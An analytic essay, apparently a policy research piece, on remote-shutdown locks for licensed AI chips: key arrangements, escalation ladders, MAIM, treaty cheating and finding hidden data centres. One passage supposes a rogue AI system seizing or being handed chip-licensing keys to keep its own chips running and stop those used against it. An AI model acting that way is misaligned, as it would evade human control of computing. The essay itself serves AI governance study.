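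A cruder safeguard is a *ratchet*, under which rules can only become more permissive. Aarne and Petrie observe that the simplest way to build one is to make updates optional, since owners will then install only those that help them. A state could buy such chips without fearing that someone would later add a shutdown power. However, the members could not tighten the rules if AI proved more dangerous than they expected.

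Whoever designs a chip's locking mechanism could also leave a backdoor that lets them switch off the chip without being on the official list of key holders. Aarne and Petrie describe chips with two security processors, each designed and made by a different bloc, that must agree before the chip does anything. A third bloc could trust the result as long as the other two did not collude. They guess that this might double the cost of security from 5% to 10%. It would not reassure everyone, because either bloc might be able to shut down the chip by making its own processor withhold agreement.

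### Nuclear weapons with two keys

American nuclear weapons stationed with allies are a precedent for this kind of shared control. Between 1959 and 1963, Britain hosted sixty Thor missiles. A British officer had the key that launched the missile, and an American officer had the key that armed its warhead, so neither government could use the weapon alone. In the 1960s, the United States also began fitting its weapons in Europe with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone without the code from arming the weapons.

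Belfield lists multiparty control among the possible security features of chips under a future agreement. Under this system, a large AI training run could begin only after every party had approved it cryptographically. Ansari compares this to the two-person rule for nuclear launches and rates it speculative because nobody has built a prototype.

The nuclear precedent shows that governments will accept another state's lock on something vital to their defence. But it is a much better guide to approving rare, dangerous acts than to keeping a country's computers running. Refusing to unlock a nuclear weapon leaves the situation unchanged, because the weapon is normally kept locked. A licensed chip is meant to run all the time, so the key holder must consent every week, and a refusal does immediate damage.

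American personnel also kept custody of the warheads, so a host government that wanted to defeat the locks would have had to seize the weapons from American guards. Licensed chips, by contrast, would sit in the withdrawing country's buildings, where its engineers could work on them undisturbed. Because the warheads belonged to the United States, an ally that ended the arrangement lost their protection but none of its own property.

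Above all, Britain and the United States were allies preparing to fight the same enemy. The parties to an AI agreement would include rivals that might gain from the shutdown of each other's chips. Although France was also an ally, Charles de Gaulle refused to have American nuclear weapons there unless France controlled them, and he built a French nuclear force. A state with locked chips could similarly build its own chip industry.

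### Stolen and misused keys

Besides governments, a thief, a disloyal official or an AI system might get hold of a signing key and use it. The damage would depend on how many signatures the chips require.

| Signatures needed to run | Keys a thief needs to license forbidden chips | Keys an attacker must disable to stop lawful chips |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 1 | 3 |
| Two of three | 2 | 2 |
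| All three | 3 | 1 |

Requiring approval from two of three members is a reasonable compromise against outsiders, even though it lets two members act together against the third. Expiring licences also offer some protection, because a thief who loses access to the key can keep the chips running only until the last forged licence runs out. Stolen update keys are more dangerous, because an attacker with enough of them could remove the locks or install rules that stop every chip.

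Replacing a stolen key may be slow, because a public key hardwired into a circuit is as hard to change after a theft as it is to tamper with. Advances in codebreaking could cause the same problem, and Dalrymple recommends building in protection against quantum computers in case owners need it within the hardware's lifetime.

A key holder can also fail to sign for innocent reasons, such as a power cut, a cyberattack or a change of government. Ansari lists unresponsive signatories among the unsolved problems of multiparty control. If all three blocs must sign, a bloc that cannot sign has the same effect as one that refuses. The agreement could allow a grace period, but that would give a departing state the same extra time.

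An AI system outside human control might misuse the keys to keep its own chips running or to stop chips that people were using against it. It might not have to steal the keys. Renewing hundreds of thousands of licences a week calls for automation, and if officials let an AI system decide which requests to approve, that system would control the key in practice. Dalrymple wants the rules to be updatable perhaps every ten minutes, to allow a response to an AI emergency. Three governments could not deliberate that fast, so they would have to agree on the emergency rules beforehand or trust a machine to choose them.

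### What each arrangement does to deterrence and assurance

Whoever controls the signatures can shut down the chips of a member that stays as well as one that leaves. Making shutdowns easier therefore strengthens deterrence but weakens members' assurance that they won't be cut off if they stay. The earlier model of withdrawal can be used to compare these two effects. In its main example, staying was worth 1 and leaving was worth 1.26 minus 0.72 times the probability that a shutdown worked.

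Suppose the locks hold with a probability of 0.8. Each key holder decides independently, refusing a genuine leaver with a probability of 0.7 and wrongly refusing a loyal member with a probability of 0.1. A wrongful shutdown costs the member everything that membership was worth, which is a harsh assumption. A then faces these choices:

| Arrangement | Chance that leaving ends in a working shutdown | Chance of a wrongful shutdown if A stays | Value of leaving | Value of staying |
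|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either B or C can license A's chips | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| B alone holds the key | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| B and C must both license A's chips | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

A stays in every case, but only by a small margin. If the chance that each key holder wrongly refuses rises from 0.10 to 0.15, A leaves in every case. With these numbers, that chance affects A's decision more than the number of signatures does.

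The choice of arrangement matters more when the key holders are timid or aggressive. If each would refuse a genuine leaver with a probability of only 0.6, and a loyal member with a probability that is still 0.10, only the mutual veto keeps A in. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the mutual veto drives A out, while letting either bloc license A's chips keeps it in comfortably. A veto therefore suits partners who might lose their nerve, and requiring only one licence suits partners who might abuse their power. The choice makes no difference if B and C always act together.

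The calculation leaves out retaliation. Under a mutual veto, A can respond to a shutdown by stopping B's and C's chips, which should make B and C more reluctant to abuse their power, but also more reluctant to punish a real exit. If only B can switch off chips, A cannot retaliate this way, and nothing in the arrangement deters B from leaving.

Common rules that no state can lift alone would still restrain a state that left the agreement, so no one would have to punish it. If the rules reduced A's chance of winning as much as a shutdown would, and the locks again held with a probability of 0.8, leaving would be worth about 0.68. Staying would be worth nearly 1, because B and C could not stop A's chips without stopping their own. In this calculation, common rules do better than every licensing arrangement in the table. But they must reliably separate forbidden training from permitted work,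 and Aarne and Petrie doubt that engineers can yet write such rules. As with any ruleset-based agreement, a state that broke its own locks would also gain an advantage over its rivals, which would still be bound.

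## Whether a shutdown can be applied by degrees

The calculations so far are for a complete shutdown, but a key holder could also slow a departing state's chips, or refuse licences only for its newest ones. Small steps harm the key holder less, so threats to take them are more believable, and they leave room to bargain. The target also learns what is coming while it still has most of its computing power.

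### Rungs, thresholds and slopes

The American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn set out the best-known scheme for applying pressure by degrees in *On Escalation* (1965). His escalation ladder has 44 rungs and six thresholds. According to a review in The Harvard Crimson (1965), it runs from an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, to "spasm war", in which a country fires its whole arsenal. Kahn did not expect real crises to move up one rung at a time. The Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022) points out that he offered the ladder as an aid to understanding, not as a template.

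In extracts published by the Hudson Institute, a think tank he helped to found, Kahn argues that either side in a limited conflict could usually win by trying harder, provided the other did not do the same. Each side holds back mainly because it fears the other's reaction, and much less because of the extra effort required. A key holder is in a similar position. Refusing one more batch of licences takes very little effort, so its main worry is what the target will do next.

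Kahn also valued thresholds that both sides can recognise without discussion. He thought no line in war was as clear as the one between using nuclear weapons and not using them, and that two or three uses would badly weaken it. For licensed chips, the clearest line is probably the first refusal to renew a licence for a chip that is already running. The difference between 80% and 60% speed has no such obvious meaning. Kahn warned that such conventions are hard to restore once someone has broken them. After one refusal, even one that lasts only a weekend, every other member knows that it can happen, and past years of reliable renewals reassure them much less.

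Schelling pictured the brink of war as a curved slope instead of a ladder. The risk of slipping grows with each step, though nobody can say exactly how much. If one of two people in a boat threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the threat is not believable. Rocking the boat is more persuasive because it might tip over. Schelling calls this a threat that leaves something to chance. It lets a government exploit the danger of a war it would never start on purpose.

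Before a state leaves the agreement, the key holder is trying to deter it and can wait. Afterwards, the key holder wants to make the state return, which Schelling observes often means starting the punishment and continuing it until the target complies. Too large a threat can then defeat its purpose, because disaster may happen before the target has had time to comply. Suppose a government needs four weeks to reverse its withdrawal, and each week of restrictions carries some risk of war. A weekly risk of 1% adds up to about 4%, while a weekly risk of 20% adds up to 59%, so war would be more likely than not even if the government had decided on the first day to return.

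### A ladder for computing power

The ladder below is only an illustration. Some of its steps come from proposals to limit AI development in general. For example, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests building chips with a cap on how many operations each can contribute to a training run, and setting in advance which chips can work together.

| Rung | What the target loses | How quickly the key holder can reverse it | What the target can do meanwhile |
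|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Warning | Nothing yet | At once | Hoard licences and order unlicensed chips |
| 2. No licences for new chips | Growth | Days | Run all its existing chips and look for another supplier |
| 3. Shorter licence periods | Its reserve of running time | At the next renewal | Work on the locks with full computing power |
| 4. Limits on cluster size | The ability to use many chips on one job | Days to weeks, if it takes an update | Spread training over many small clusters |
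| 5. Block on large training runs | New frontier models | Days to weeks, plus time to restart the runs | Use and refine the models it already has |
| 6. Reduced speed | Part of all its licensed computing, including civilian services | Hours to days | Ration computing power and protect its priorities |
| 7. Full stop | All its licensed computing | Hours to days, though services may recover more slowly | Use unlicensed chips, break the locks or retaliate |
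| 8. Permanent disablement | The chips themselves | Never | Build or buy replacements, with less reason to negotiate |

An ordinary operating licence could not provide all of these rungs, because it does not depend on what the chip is doing. A key holder can refuse or shorten the licence, and can slow a chip that is built to allow it, such as the design that falls back to 1% performance. Rungs 4 and 5 need hardware that can detect which other chips it is connected to or what kind of work it is doing. Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of a partial substitute, chips that can run AI models but cannot train them efficiently, as "medium". A state would have to buy such chips before any dispute began.

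Without intermediate steps, the key holder has to go from inconveniencing the target to slowing all its licensed chips. A general slowdown lets the target's government choose who bears the loss. Suppose a state has 100 units of licensed computing power and, after leaving the agreement, uses 20 for a forbidden training run and 80 for everything else. At half speed, it has the equivalent of 50 units. If the government still gives the training run 20, only 30 remain for everything else, and banks, hospitals and businesses lose more than 60% of their computing power.

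A block on large training runs would hit the project directly and spare the hospitals, but it would leave a state that withdraws no worse off than one that stays, because it takes away only what the agreement already forbade. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains the difference between deterrence by denial, which makes a forbidden act likely to fail, and deterrence by punishment, which leaves a state worse off even if the act succeeds. Strategists often consider denial more stable and less escalatory, but it may not deter unless failure is nearly certain. A state facing only rung 5 might as well leave and try to defeat the block. Rungs 6 and 7 add punishment, so it might make sense to impose the block immediately and hold the full stop in reserve.

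The block would also come too late against a state that already had a dangerous model. Barnett and colleagues note that authorities would then have to restrict inference, which means running a finished model, partly to prevent uncontrolled automation of AI research. Authorities might also have to restrict post-training, the further training that extends what a model can do. A restriction on inference is harder to confine to the forbidden project, because public chatbots run on inference too.

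Shorter licences make accidental stoppages more likely, even though they seem the gentlest way to put pressure on running chips. Suppose each renewal has a 0.1% chance of failing by mistake. Over a year, a data centre would then have an accidental stoppage with a probability of about 1% on monthly licences, 5% on weekly licences and 31% on daily licences. The key holder would be most likely to shorten the licences during a crisis, when the target would be least inclined to believe that a stoppage was an accident.

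Permanently disabling the chips has a different drawback, because the target can no longer negotiate to have them restarted. Kahn expected a country that struck first in a nuclear war to spare its enemy's cities initially, partly to keep the people in them as hostages it could bargain with. Destroying the chips makes sense mainly when the key holder has given up on bargaining or believes that the locks are about to fail.

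### Time to bargain and time to escape

The lower rungs give the target time to replace its chips. In the earlier example of a hardware purge, a state had 100 units of computing power, 80 of them switchable. Suppose that, once alarmed, it can replace 40 units a year at a steady rate. If the key holder stops all 80 units without warning, the state's shortfall averages 40 units over two years, a loss of 80 unit-years. If the key holder first spends six months on the lower rungs, only 60 switchable units remain, and a full stop then deprives the state of 45 unit-years, which reduces the key holder's leverage by nearly half.

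A state that can replace only six units a year would still have 77 switchable units after those six months, and the damage from a full stop would fall by only about 7%. Gradual pressure therefore does little to weaken the threat of a full stop against a state with no other supplier, but weakens it much more against a state with a large chip industry of its own.

The first three rungs also do not slow a training run. In Gan's model of a monitored pause, a follower that broke away in month 12 needed 8.6 months to catch up. If the other members spent three of those months on warnings and shorter licences, they would have 5.6 months left for everything else.

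A sudden full stop avoids these delays, but the threat of one is less credible because the key holder would have to accept blame for every hospital and bank affected. Once a state has lost all its licensed computing, the key holder can also threaten little more by withholding signatures. According to the Georgetown Security Studies Review, continued escalation is especially likely when a state faces an existential threat or is losing at the current level of conflict. A government whose chips have all stopped might believe that both are true.

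An automatic schedule could combine some of the advantages. For example, a treaty could make each weekly allowance a tenth smaller than the last, which would leave a departing state with just under half its licensed computing after seven weeks. The state could stop the decline by suspending its notice. Schelling imagined a box that would spin a roulette wheel once a day, with some chance of starting a war, until the enemy complied. He reasoned that the more automatic the device was, the less the enemy would gain by waiting to see who backed down first. The schedule would have the same effect without the daily chance of war, and the key holder would not have to decide again each week. It would also give the departing state an exact timetable for its purge.

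### How a restriction can be misread

A key holder may intend a limited measure against AI training, but the target will judge it by what stops working. The same chips can train a model one week and serve customers the next, and the same data centre may process satellite images for the armed forces. If all this work slows down at once, the target's officials cannot reliably tell which part the key holder wanted to affect.

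Political scientists have studied this problem in war. *Inadvertent Escalation* (Posen 1992) argues that conventional fighting between nuclear-armed states can create pressure to use nuclear weapons, even without an accident and even if neither side wants a nuclear war. For instance, bombing an airfield to win an air battle may also destroy aircraft that carry nuclear weapons. The other side then sees its nuclear force shrinking, even though the attacker considers the operation conventional.

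Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, applies the idea to satellites, radars and communication systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An attack on them could lead to nuclear escalation in several ways, and each has a counterpart in a chip shutdown:

- **Crisis instability.** A state that fears losing its nuclear forces may use them early. If it relied on licensed chips to detect an attack or pass on orders, a shutdown could create the same fear.
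- **Misinterpreted warning.** The target may take an attack meant to win a conventional battle as preparation for a nuclear strike. A government whose intelligence systems slowed down during a dispute over AI might similarly conclude that an invasion was coming.
- **The damage-limitation window.** A state may expect to lose the systems it would need to limit the damage of a nuclear war, and take risks while it still has them. Expiring licences would give this window a known closing date.

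How well the comparison holds depends on what armed forces run on licensed chips. A prudent government would keep its nuclear warning and command systems off any chip that a rival could stop. This would be a unilateral measure, and in a policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, Acton calls such measures the most promising way to reduce the risk for now. But the exempt chips would sit in secret military sites, where inspectors could not easily check that nobody was using them to train a forbidden model. The baseline ruleset would help with civilian services, but a state might not want to reveal its military workloads to get them approved.

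The danger of a wider war doesn't clearly favour either side. *Conflicts that leave something to chance*, a formal model building on Schelling's ideas, finds that the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation can either raise or lower the conventional effort a state needs for deterrence, because the risk makes fighting worse for everyone. Entangled chips could likewise make a state more afraid to leave the agreement and the key holder more afraid to punish it for leaving.

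### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The most widely discussed plan for restraining AI development by graduated threats of sabotage is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in March 2025. They expect that no major power would let a rival gain lasting dominance through superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM a state would attack a rival's project before it succeeded, rather than rely on retaliation after an attack as in nuclear deterrence.

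The sabotage ladder goes from covert interference in training runs, through open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites as precedents the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the Allied sabotage of Germany's in the Second World War. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* adds assassinating researchers, missile strikes, and a high-altitude nuclear explosion that would wreck electronics across the continental United States.

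MAIM's supporters want states to disclose their escalation ladders in advance. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) recommends that governments explain which activities would provoke more severe sabotage, keep discussing where the limits lie, and avoid hardening data centres in ways that would alarm a rival. Its main example of a limit is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human involvement. If talks fail to make the limit clear, a small act of sabotage can do so before anyone resorts to more severe sabotage.

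Critics doubt that anyone could identify the moment to act. MIRI argues that automated research increases smoothly, so a state could approach the limit in steps too small to justify an attack, and that recursive self-improvement might then move too fast for a rival to respond. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that chips and data centres are an unreliable guide to progress. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence. It might also miss a new algorithm. Since each side would know the other could make such mistakes, each might be tempted to attack first.

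Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They also argue that deterrence can work without exact limits, since American generals have never said how destructive a cyberattack must be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid. For the danger of mistaken attacks, they blame the race for superintelligence rather than MAIM. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also finds that a race would raise the risk of escalation, though it counts that risk as a serious cost of deterrence. The argument about exact limits is persuasive for flagrant acts, such as an attack on the power grid, but less so for research that is legal, continuous and mostly invisible.

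Other critics question whether sabotage would do enough damage to deter a state. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) observes that a state loses about as much by stopping its AI programme voluntarily as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. According to MIRI, sabotage would probably cause only delay, because developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably hit only 11% of those it could have reached. To deter a determined state, an attacker would have to threaten to punish it by targeting things other than AI, which is much more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project. Preparing for it would take up the rival's time and money, and a state that kept hardening its data centres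 after several warnings would reveal its intentions.

That last inference would be weaker for licensed chips, because a state that responds to a warning by buying unlicensed chips may only want insurance against a shutdown.

Delaney, who had earlier criticised MAIM with Peter Wildeford, later estimated about a 25% chance that it would work as described. This is the product of three estimates: a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. These are personal judgements, but they show how several steps can each be fairly likely and still be unlikely to all happen. Some researchers at RAND would rather make countries less vulnerable to a rival's success. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*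 proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience, and *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience.

### How a lapsed licence differs from sabotage

Letting a licence lapse destroys nothing and requires no attack on another country's territory. A training run can continue from its last saved copy when the next licence arrives. If the departing state accepted the locks when it joined, it also consented to the possibility of a lapse. Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja reject that description because they consider such threats a form of self-defence. A lock would avoid much of that dispute if the state had agreed to it, but not if a supplier had imposed it on its customers.

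A full shutdown also avoids the objection that a state loses no more by being sabotaged than by holding back. A member that stays in the agreement gives up only forbidden AI work, but one that leaves could also lose the everyday use of its licensed chips. A license lapse affects every licensed chip whose lock holds, while a cyberattack may reach only some of its targets. But a lapse has no effect on unlicensed chips, which a missile can destroy as easily as licensed ones.

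Licence restrictions are better suited than cyberattacks to a series of escalating steps announced in advance. If a government describes how it would break into a rival's data centre, the rival can repair the weakness. The rival could also learn from a published schedule of licence restrictions which chips to replace, but it would still need a supplier, and replacing them would take years.

An agreement might combine expiring licences with harsher measures, such as the last-resort sabotage and strikes in Scher and colleagues' draft. A departing state might then take the first lapsed licence as a sign that strikes would follow, and start dispersing its chips and armed forces.

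## Whether states would cheat in secret instead of leaving openly

Most of the shutdowns considered so far begin when a state announces that it is leaving. But a state could stay in the agreement, keep its licences, and train a forbidden model on chips that nobody else knows about. Remote shutdown makes leaving openly more harmful to a state, so it could lead some states to cheat in secret, which the other members would find much harder to respond to in time.

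### Staying, leaving or cheating

Suppose that complying with the agreement is worth 1 to a state. Leaving openly is worth 1.2 if the others cannot shut down its chips and 0.8 if they can. Cheating is worth 1.4 if nobody finds out and 0.5 if somebody does. If d is the chance of detection, cheating is worth on average

1.4(1 − d) + 0.5d = 1.4 − 0.9d

| Chance of detection (d) | Average value of cheating | Best choice without a shutdown power | Best choice with one |
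|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.31 | Cheat | Cheat |
| 0.35 | 1.085 | Leave openly | Cheat |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | Leave openly | Stay and comply |

Below a d of about 0.22, the threat makes no difference, because the state would cheat anyway. Between 0.22 and 0.44, it leads a state that would have left openly to cheat in secret instead. Above 0.44, it keeps the state in the agreement and compliant, as the threat's supporters intend.

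At d = 0.35, no penalty for leaving would make this state comply, because cheating is worth more to it than complying. Changing that penalty can only affect whether the state leaves or cheats. To make it comply, the members would have to raise the chance of detection, or punish cheating so heavily that being caught was worth less than about 0.26 to the state.

### What the example depends on

The example sets the value of being caught at 0.5 whether or not a shutdown power exists, which is probably wrong, since the other states could also stop licensing a cheating state's chips once they caught it. Suppose being caught is worth 0.9 without a shutdown power and 0.5 with one. At d = 0.35, cheating without the shutdown power would then be worth 1.225, slightly more than leaving, so the state would cheat even without the threat. The threat would make a state cheat instead of leaving only if d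 were between 0.40 and 0.44, so the worry about states substituting cheating for leaving would nearly disappear. However, a state that had already moved its most valued work to unlicensed chips would lose much less from a shutdown if caught.

Being caught also does a state no harm unless somebody acts on the discovery. NIPP (2026), a publication of an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The history of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty gives this some support. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile that the treaty banned, but stayed in the treaty until 2019. Russia denied the charge and did not leave either. In the example, if members act on only half of the violations they detect, d has to exceed 0.89,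 rather than 0.44, before the state complies.

A longer forbidden project is also more likely to be discovered. If each month brings a 5% chance of discovery, the total chance reaches 43% after eleven months and 46% after twelve. The state in the example would therefore risk a project that took ten months but not one that took fourteen. Faster AI progress would shorten the project and make cheating more attractive, even if inspectors worked equally well.

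The value of 1.4 for successful cheating assumes that the hidden project is large enough to matter. If a state could hide only a small cluster, successful cheating might be worth 1.2, and the state would comply once d passed 0.29. Members could discourage cheating by limiting how much computing power a state could hide, even if they could not reliably find all of it.

Finally, the state acts on its own estimate of d. A government that puts its chance of being caught at 35% will cheat even if the true figure is 60%. Members could correct the mistake by revealing what they can detect, but the government would then also know what to hide.

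### Why a state would announce its exit

Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, asks why a government would leave a treaty publicly if it could cheat with little risk of discovery. One reason is that leaving is lawful. A state that follows the withdrawal procedure breaks no promise, so the other members cannot impose the treaty's penalties on it. It may also suffer little damage to its reputation, and it can explain its reasons openly.

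States can also use withdrawal to bargain. The United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s, cutting off its funding to pressure them, and later rejoined both. Helfer observes that this tactic works especially well for treaties that coordinate behaviour, such as those on radio frequencies or air traffic control. Nobody gains by secretly using the wrong frequency, so a dissatisfied member has to complain in public.

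A member of an agreement to limit AI can gain a great deal by secretly breaking it while its rivals hold back. A state that leaves openly gives up that advantage, because the others can resume their own work as soon as they receive notice. States therefore have a reason to prefer cheating even if nobody would punish them for leaving. The ability to shut down chips remotely weakens the usual reasons for leaving openly, because a government that gave notice in order to renegotiate would risk losing its computing power.

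Helfer describes withdrawal clauses as a safety valve for states that would otherwise become habitual violators. In a 1984 experiment that Helfer cites, Orbell and colleagues gave people playing a prisoner's dilemma the option to leave the game for a fixed payment. They expected cooperators to leave, because cooperators were earning less. Instead, defectors left in greater numbers, which the researchers attributed to an ethical impulse or concern for the group among the cooperators. If governments behaved the same way, making exit painful would stop many of the states most likely to cheat from leaving. Volunteers playing for small sums are weak evidence about governments, but the result does suggest that a painless exit can lead potential cheats to leave.

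However, Helfer notes that restrictive exit terms can discourage less committed states from joining. A government that already planned to break the rules might refuse to put locks on its chips. Other states would at least know its position, but they would then face a rival whose chips were all unlicensed.

Long notice periods are a compromise between free exit and heavy penalties. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) cites Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010) for the idea that withdrawal clauses reduce free-riding most when the notice period is relatively long. States join more readily because they know they can leave, and they have less to fear from a partner's sudden departure. But a notice period does not restrain a state that cheats in secret without giving notice.

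### States that cheated first or never left

North Korea cheated before it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It joined in 1985 but did not accept international inspections until 1992, when it reported separating a small amount of plutonium once. The inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times, and American satellite images suggested that it had two undeclared waste sites. In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded access to them. North Korea refused and announced its withdrawal the following month, then suspended the notice in June, a day before it would have taken effect.

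North Korea froze its plutonium plants under a 1994 deal with the United States, in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. In October 2002, American officials confronted it over a suspected secret programme to enrich uranium. The United States and its partners then halted the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

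In both crises, the threat to leave followed an accusation of cheating. North Korea worked in secret first and withdrew openly later, whereas the worked example treats the two as alternatives. A state with licensed chips might also do one and then the other, building up unlicensed computing power while it was a member and leaving when someone discovered the project or when a shutdown would no longer do much harm. The threat of shutdown would then lengthen the secret stage.

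The comparison is limited because nobody could remotely switch off North Korea's reactor, and a poor, isolated country had much less to lose than a large economy that depends on AI. The fuel oil was the closest thing North Korea had to a licensed chip, because others could stop supplying it. Stopping the supply after the accusation did not bring North Korea back into compliance.

The Soviet Union cheated for longer and never withdrew. It was one of the three depositary governments for the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The convention allowed withdrawal on three months' notice, but the United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and an open Soviet exit might have led it to resume work on them. The convention also had no inspectors, so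 the chance of detection, d, was low. When an anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk killed more than sixty people in 1979, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

Iraq cheated while inspectors were visiting. In the 1980s they regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared at its Tuwaitha research centre, while secret weapons work went on in other buildings there and at sites they never saw. The full extent came out only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. An AI agreement under which inspectors monitored only declared data centres would have the same weakness. Licences would not correct it, because refusing a licence has no effect on chips that don't need one.

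### Chips that go missing

A government could equip a secret data centre by diverting some of its declared chips and reporting them as lost. Aarne and Petrie call this the "missing chips problem". Since some chips really do get lost or stolen, the government could plausibly deny the diversion.

Suppose a member has a million licensed chips and loses 0.5% of them a year by accident. If it reported losing 1.5%, it could hide the extra 10,000 chips, which would be enough for a sizeable secret cluster. Other members might suspect this, but they could not prove it by inspecting the remaining chips.

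Random inspections work better against chips that a state still claims to have. Aarne and Petrie calculate that testing one in every thousand finished devices would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. If inspectors checked chips in use at the same rate, they would almost certainly notice if 10,000 were missing from the buildings where their owner said they were. A cheating state would therefore do better to report the chips as lost, so the agreement needs some other way to deal with such reports.

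With operating licences, the other members don't have to decide whether to believe a government that reports its chips gone. Each licence is for a particular chip, so the key holder can stop issuing licences for any chip reported gone. An honest owner loses nothing by this, but if the report was false, the chips in the secret data centre stop when their current licences run out, and they stay off unless the government's engineers can defeat the locks. Aarne and Petrie add that the refusal must be verifiable, in case a key holder friendly to the owner keeps issuing licences.

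Shutting down missing chips is probably the least controversial use of a shutdown power. It takes no computing power from hospitals or businesses, and a government that denies having the chips can hardly object when they are switched off. Members who rejected a general shutdown might still accept a rule limited to missing chips, but they would have to trust the key holder not to use the power more widely.

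Chips made without a lock cannot be shut down remotely unless one is added later. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of these chips, based on chipmakers' records, followed by inspections and a recall of some to add locks. They expect good coverage because a fairly small number of large companies own most data-centre chips. But a government might make companies under its control falsify their records, and nobody could conclusively prove that the government had no secret data centre.

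Under an agreement that holds training runs to a fixed limit, an old chip remains useful for exceeding the limit until it wears out. Petrie and Aarne estimate that older chips would become less of a worry within about four years as they fell behind the frontier, but this assumes that the frontier keeps moving.

### Finding a secret data centre

The stock of unlocked chips is already very large. *How to Catch a GPU* cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. Further work could probably trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. It is very unlikely that one state holds them all, but a million is still a lot, since the most powerful data centre of 2026, xAI's Colossus 2, has a capacity equivalent to 1.4 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's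 *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

Knowing who owns a chip is easier than knowing where it is. The facilities Epoch AI has identified house only about 15% of the world's AI chips, although it looked only for large facilities. Satellites can find these mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large chillers or cooling towers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. The coolers for 1,000 chips resemble those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

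The table compares what searchers can see with what a hidden site could do. Its last two columns show how long the site would need, at full theoretical speed, to reach two proposed limits on training runs. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10^24 operations, and other proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* set the limit at 10^27. Real training would take perhaps two or three times as long.

| Size of site (H100 equivalents) | Chance of finding it | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^27 operations |
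|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very good; hard to conceal | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | Good, unless someone is hiding it | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Poor | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | Very poor from outside | 4 months | 320 years |

A state secretly breaking the looser limit would need a site so big that others would have a good chance of finding it. Under the stricter limit, a cluster of 1,000 chips, which is unlikely to be seen from outside, could exceed the limit in about a month of real training. A run just above 10^24 operations would be far less dangerous than one above 10^27, at least with present methods. But better algorithms are steadily reducing the computing power needed for a given capability, so a limit has to fall over time to keep out the same dangers, towards the sizes that are hardest to detect.

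The satellite evidence is encouraging but limited to one published study, in which a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. The study did not test the classifier on sites that someone was trying to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out if a state actively conceals them. Intelligence agencies may be better at finding sites than the published research suggests.

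Electricity records are of limited help in finding secret data centres. A data centre that draws a steady 10 megawatts can look the same in these records as some cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills, and outsiders would need the local utility's cooperation to see the figures. Smaller sites can also be used together. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing power, and that even a perfect analysis of a building may not show who is using it.

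For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret buildings. They also expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and the Soviet case supports this, since a defector revealed what satellites had not. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking the records of firms that supply other specialised data-centre equipment, and questioning implausible uses of known sites, such as a billion dollars' worth of computing for weather simulations.

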